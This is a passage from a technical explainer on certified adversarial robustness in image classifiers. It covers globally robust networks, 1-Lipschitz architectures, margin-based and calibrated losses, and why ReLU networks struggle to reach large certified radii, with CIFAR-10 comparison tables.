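| Spectral norm penalty | 98.27 | 73.66 | 20.35 | 1.39 |
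| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38 | 86.90 | 55.11 | 17.69 |

The attack failed on more than half of the images at perturbation size 0.5, but the median certified radius was only about 0.029. The attack used 100 iterations and no random restarts, so part of this gap may be due to a weak attack. A modified network reached a median certified radius above 0.08, but its clean accuracy fell to 86%.

### Globally robust networks

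Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, replaced the adjustment to every incorrect logit with one extra class, which stands for "not certified". Suppose that the network predicts class j, and that Kᵢ bounds how fast the difference between logits j and i can change. For a target radius ε, the extra logit is

z_extra = max over i ≠ j of (zᵢ + ε·Kᵢ)

The extra class's output is the highest value any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after a perturbation of size ε. If this output is not the largest, the prediction is certified at that radius. The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy on the K + 1 outputs penalises predictions that are wrong or uncertified.

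Separate constants for the logit differences make the test more precise. In the earlier linear classifier, the logits were 2 for horse, 0 for deer and −1 for dog, with constants of 2 for horse minus deer and 5 for horse minus dog. With ε = 0.5, deer could reach 1 and dog 1.5, both below the horse logit, so the network certifies "horse". With ε = 0.7, which exceeds the robust radius of 0.6, dog could reach 2.5, so the network correctly selects the extra class. A single constant for the whole output would give an extra logit of 2.94 at ε = 0.5, and the network would reject a safe prediction.

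The extra logit comes from the class that could overtake the predicted class under the smallest perturbation, which need not be the class with the second-highest logit. Lipschitz-margin training with a single Lipschitz constant adds the same amount to every incorrect logit. Leino and colleagues argue that using the extra logit avoids penalising the network for distant decision boundaries.

They bound the constants globally, although local bounds can be tighter, and justify this with a theorem about finite sets of images. If local constants certify every image in such a set, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those images and certifies all of them with a global constant. Its score grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary, so it has no unnecessarily steep regions. The theorem does not show that training will find this classifier or that the classifier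 will label new images correctly.

The table compares the method with other certified approaches on CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. KW bounds the outputs with a convex relaxation, and BCP trains with local Lipschitz bounds. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Training time is seconds per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

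| Method | Clean accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | Training time | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 minutes | not reported |
| Globally robust network | 77.0 | 58.4 | 92 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 65.7 | 51.3 | 2.6 hours | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 60.1 | 50.9 | 8.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.1 | 64.2 | not reported | 10.2 hours |

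The globally robust network has higher clean and certified accuracy than the other two methods with deterministic guarantees, and it certifies images almost instantly. Each epoch takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training, and the method needs 800 epochs. The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by nearly nine points.

Some of the remaining gap exists because the global bound is loose. It was 15.8 on this network, while the steepest slope found by a search was 11.0. The exact global constant must be at least 11.0, so using it could raise certified accuracy to about 64% at most. The local constants found by the search averaged only 3.7, so a good local bound might certify more images.

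A certificate can also be wrong because of how it is computed. Brau and colleagues report that a formal verification project found exploitable flaws in the reference code for globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. The published network had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at that radius. The power method can also make the certified radius too large, because it approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below and underestimates it if stopped early.

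### Networks with a constant of 1

Designers can avoid estimating the constant of a finished network by building every layer so that it never increases distances. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its logit vector never moves further than the input does. A linear layer has this property if no singular value of its weight matrix exceeds 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce this:

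- **A penalty** pulls the weights towards an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, but does not guarantee that they get there.
- **A parameterisation** computes the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- **A constrained optimiser** starts with orthogonal weights and moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

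If a network is built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, the certified L2 radius is the margin divided by √2, which takes a single forward pass to compute. The fourth premise of the argument for flattening also holds, because training cannot raise the constant above 1. Any loss that increases an image's margin in this network therefore increases its certified radius too.

The fixed constant keeps the margins small, which creates a problem for ordinary cross-entropy. With nine level incorrect classes, the margin of 0.34 in Brau and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz example gives the true class a probability of just 0.135, so cross-entropy treats the image as almost a complete failure. Hinge loss avoids probabilities altogether:

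L = max(0, √2·ε − margin)

It falls to zero as soon as the image has a certified radius of ε. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the true logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t:

L = t · ln(1 + Σ exp((zₖ − z_true + m)/t))

The sum runs over the incorrect classes. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes hinge loss with target margin m, so the only incorrect logit that matters is the largest. When t is very large, the loss pushes down every incorrect logit almost equally. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

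### More margin against the nearest rival

The offset m sets the same margin for every incorrect class. EMMA, a loss from 2023, instead varies the offset by image and class. According to Brau and colleagues, it requires a large radius against the competing class that is close, rather than uniformly against all classes.

A simplified version that applies the offset only to the runner-up shows the effect. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph logits of 1.0 for horse, 0.8 for deer, 0.3 for dog and 0 for the other seven classes. The target radius is 0.5, so the offset is 0.71, and the temperature is 0.25. With a uniform offset, deer receives 70% of the downward push on the incorrect logits, and the seven classes at 0 together receive 20%. Applying the offset to deer alone raises its share to 98%.

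Complement entropy would be a poor guide for the same photograph. It is 2.15 out of a possible 2.20, so the incorrect classes look almost equally likely, but the certified radius is only 0.14. Increasing the entropy further would lower the deer and dog logits and raise the seven lowest ones. Raising those seven doesn't increase the radius, because deer is the only incorrect class that affects it. Since the Lipschitz constant is fixed, lowering the deer logit to the level of the next rival increases the radius, but making all nine rivals equal has no benefit in itself.

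BRONet, a more recent 1-Lipschitz design, also uses a loss that prioritizes some images over others. The loss gives less reward for extra margin on images that already exceed the target margin, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the rest.

### Scaling the constant to match confidence with accuracy

The temperature usually has to be tuned by hand. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) sets it automatically by allowing the Lipschitz constant L to differ from 1. Multiplying the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by L has the same effect on the loss as training it at temperature 1/L. The method adjusts L until the network is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides L by T, so L falls if the network is overconfident and rises if it is underconfident.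 Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AutoAttack used an L2 budget of 0.5, and the certified radius is 36/255.

| Training | Clean, % | Calibration error, % | AutoAttack, % | Certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
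| Ordinary | 92.95 | 4.72 | 0.28 | none |
| Label smoothing | 93.11 | 6.00 | 0.57 | none |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | 7.67 | 61.88 | none |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.14 | 23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17 | 13.46 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73 | 1.60 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

Networks trained with label smoothing have 0.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, while those in this table with a controlled Lipschitz constant keep at least 41%. A much looser fixed constant of 128 still gives 32.76%. This is the clearest available comparison between limiting the Lipschitz constant and only softening the outputs, although label smoothing, unlike COT and GCE, also limits the margin.

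LiST produces well-calibrated networks but has little effect on robustness. With an offset of 3, its certified accuracy is 0.9 points higher than that of a network with a fixed constant of 4, and its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. Dividing the fixed-constant network's logits by a temperature after training could also improve its calibration without changing any certified radius, but Chiron and colleagues deliberately evaluated the baselines without this correction.

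Without an offset, the calibrated constant was about 35, and certified accuracy was far below its best value. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that calibration need not maximise robustness. Their main comparison gives a certified accuracy of 34.52% for this setting, but a later table gives 25.78% for what appears to be the same configuration. The difference is about five times the reported standard deviation.

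In this comparison, adversarial training is ten points more accurate than the LiST network with an offset on clean images and nine points more accurate under AutoAttack, but it certifies none of its predictions, whereas the LiST network provides a deterministic guarantee. At nearly the same clean accuracy, certified accuracy has risen from 58.4% for the globally robust network in 2021 to 63.06% here, with a different architecture. Both results could still improve, since Brau and colleagues report that training on artificially generated images adds up to 8% to certified accuracy in some cases.

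### Why suitable functions are hard to train

The data would allow much larger radii. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away, in the L2 norm, from the nearest image of another class. A classifier built from distances to the nearest images, much like Yang and colleagues' later one, could therefore certify those images at a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual test radius. Such a classifier is likely to generalise poorly, but the networks that Huster and colleagues trained had small certified radii even on the training images, and a larger network or longer training barely improved them. This underfitting suggests that the networks could not represent the functions needed for larger radii.

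Huster and colleagues traced the problem to the combination of ReLU units and layer-by-layer bounds. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the product of its layer norms is then 2. They proved that, in the L-infinity norm, no other ReLU network does better:

1. For a function of one variable, add up all the changes in its slope, then add the absolute values of its slopes at the far left and far right.
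2. If the product of the layer norms is k, this total cannot exceed 2k.
3. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2.

The product of layer norms, which bounds a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, increases with each bend the network adds. The slope of sin(x) never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the bound grows without limit as the network fits more of the sine wave's oscillations. Penalizing this product therefore conflicts directly with fitting the data, even when the function is not steep.

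Different activations remove this obstacle. GroupSort, introduced in 2019, sorts the values in small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. A network can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x, −x), sorting it and keeping the larger value. In the L-infinity norm, both layers and the sorting step have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Leino and colleagues found that MinMax, the version that sorts pairs, substantially improved certified accuracy, although their ReLU networks already matched or beat KW and BCP.

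Brau and colleagues cite a proof that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof uses the L-infinity norm and does not transfer directly to L2. According to a 2025 theorem, 1-Lipschitz residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output, can do the same even with ReLU. The question is still open for functions with several outputs, which a ten-class classifier needs.

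These theorems guarantee that suitable networks exist, but not that training on 50,000 images will find them. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so more data helps, but large gains require much more of it. Architecture is another limit. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
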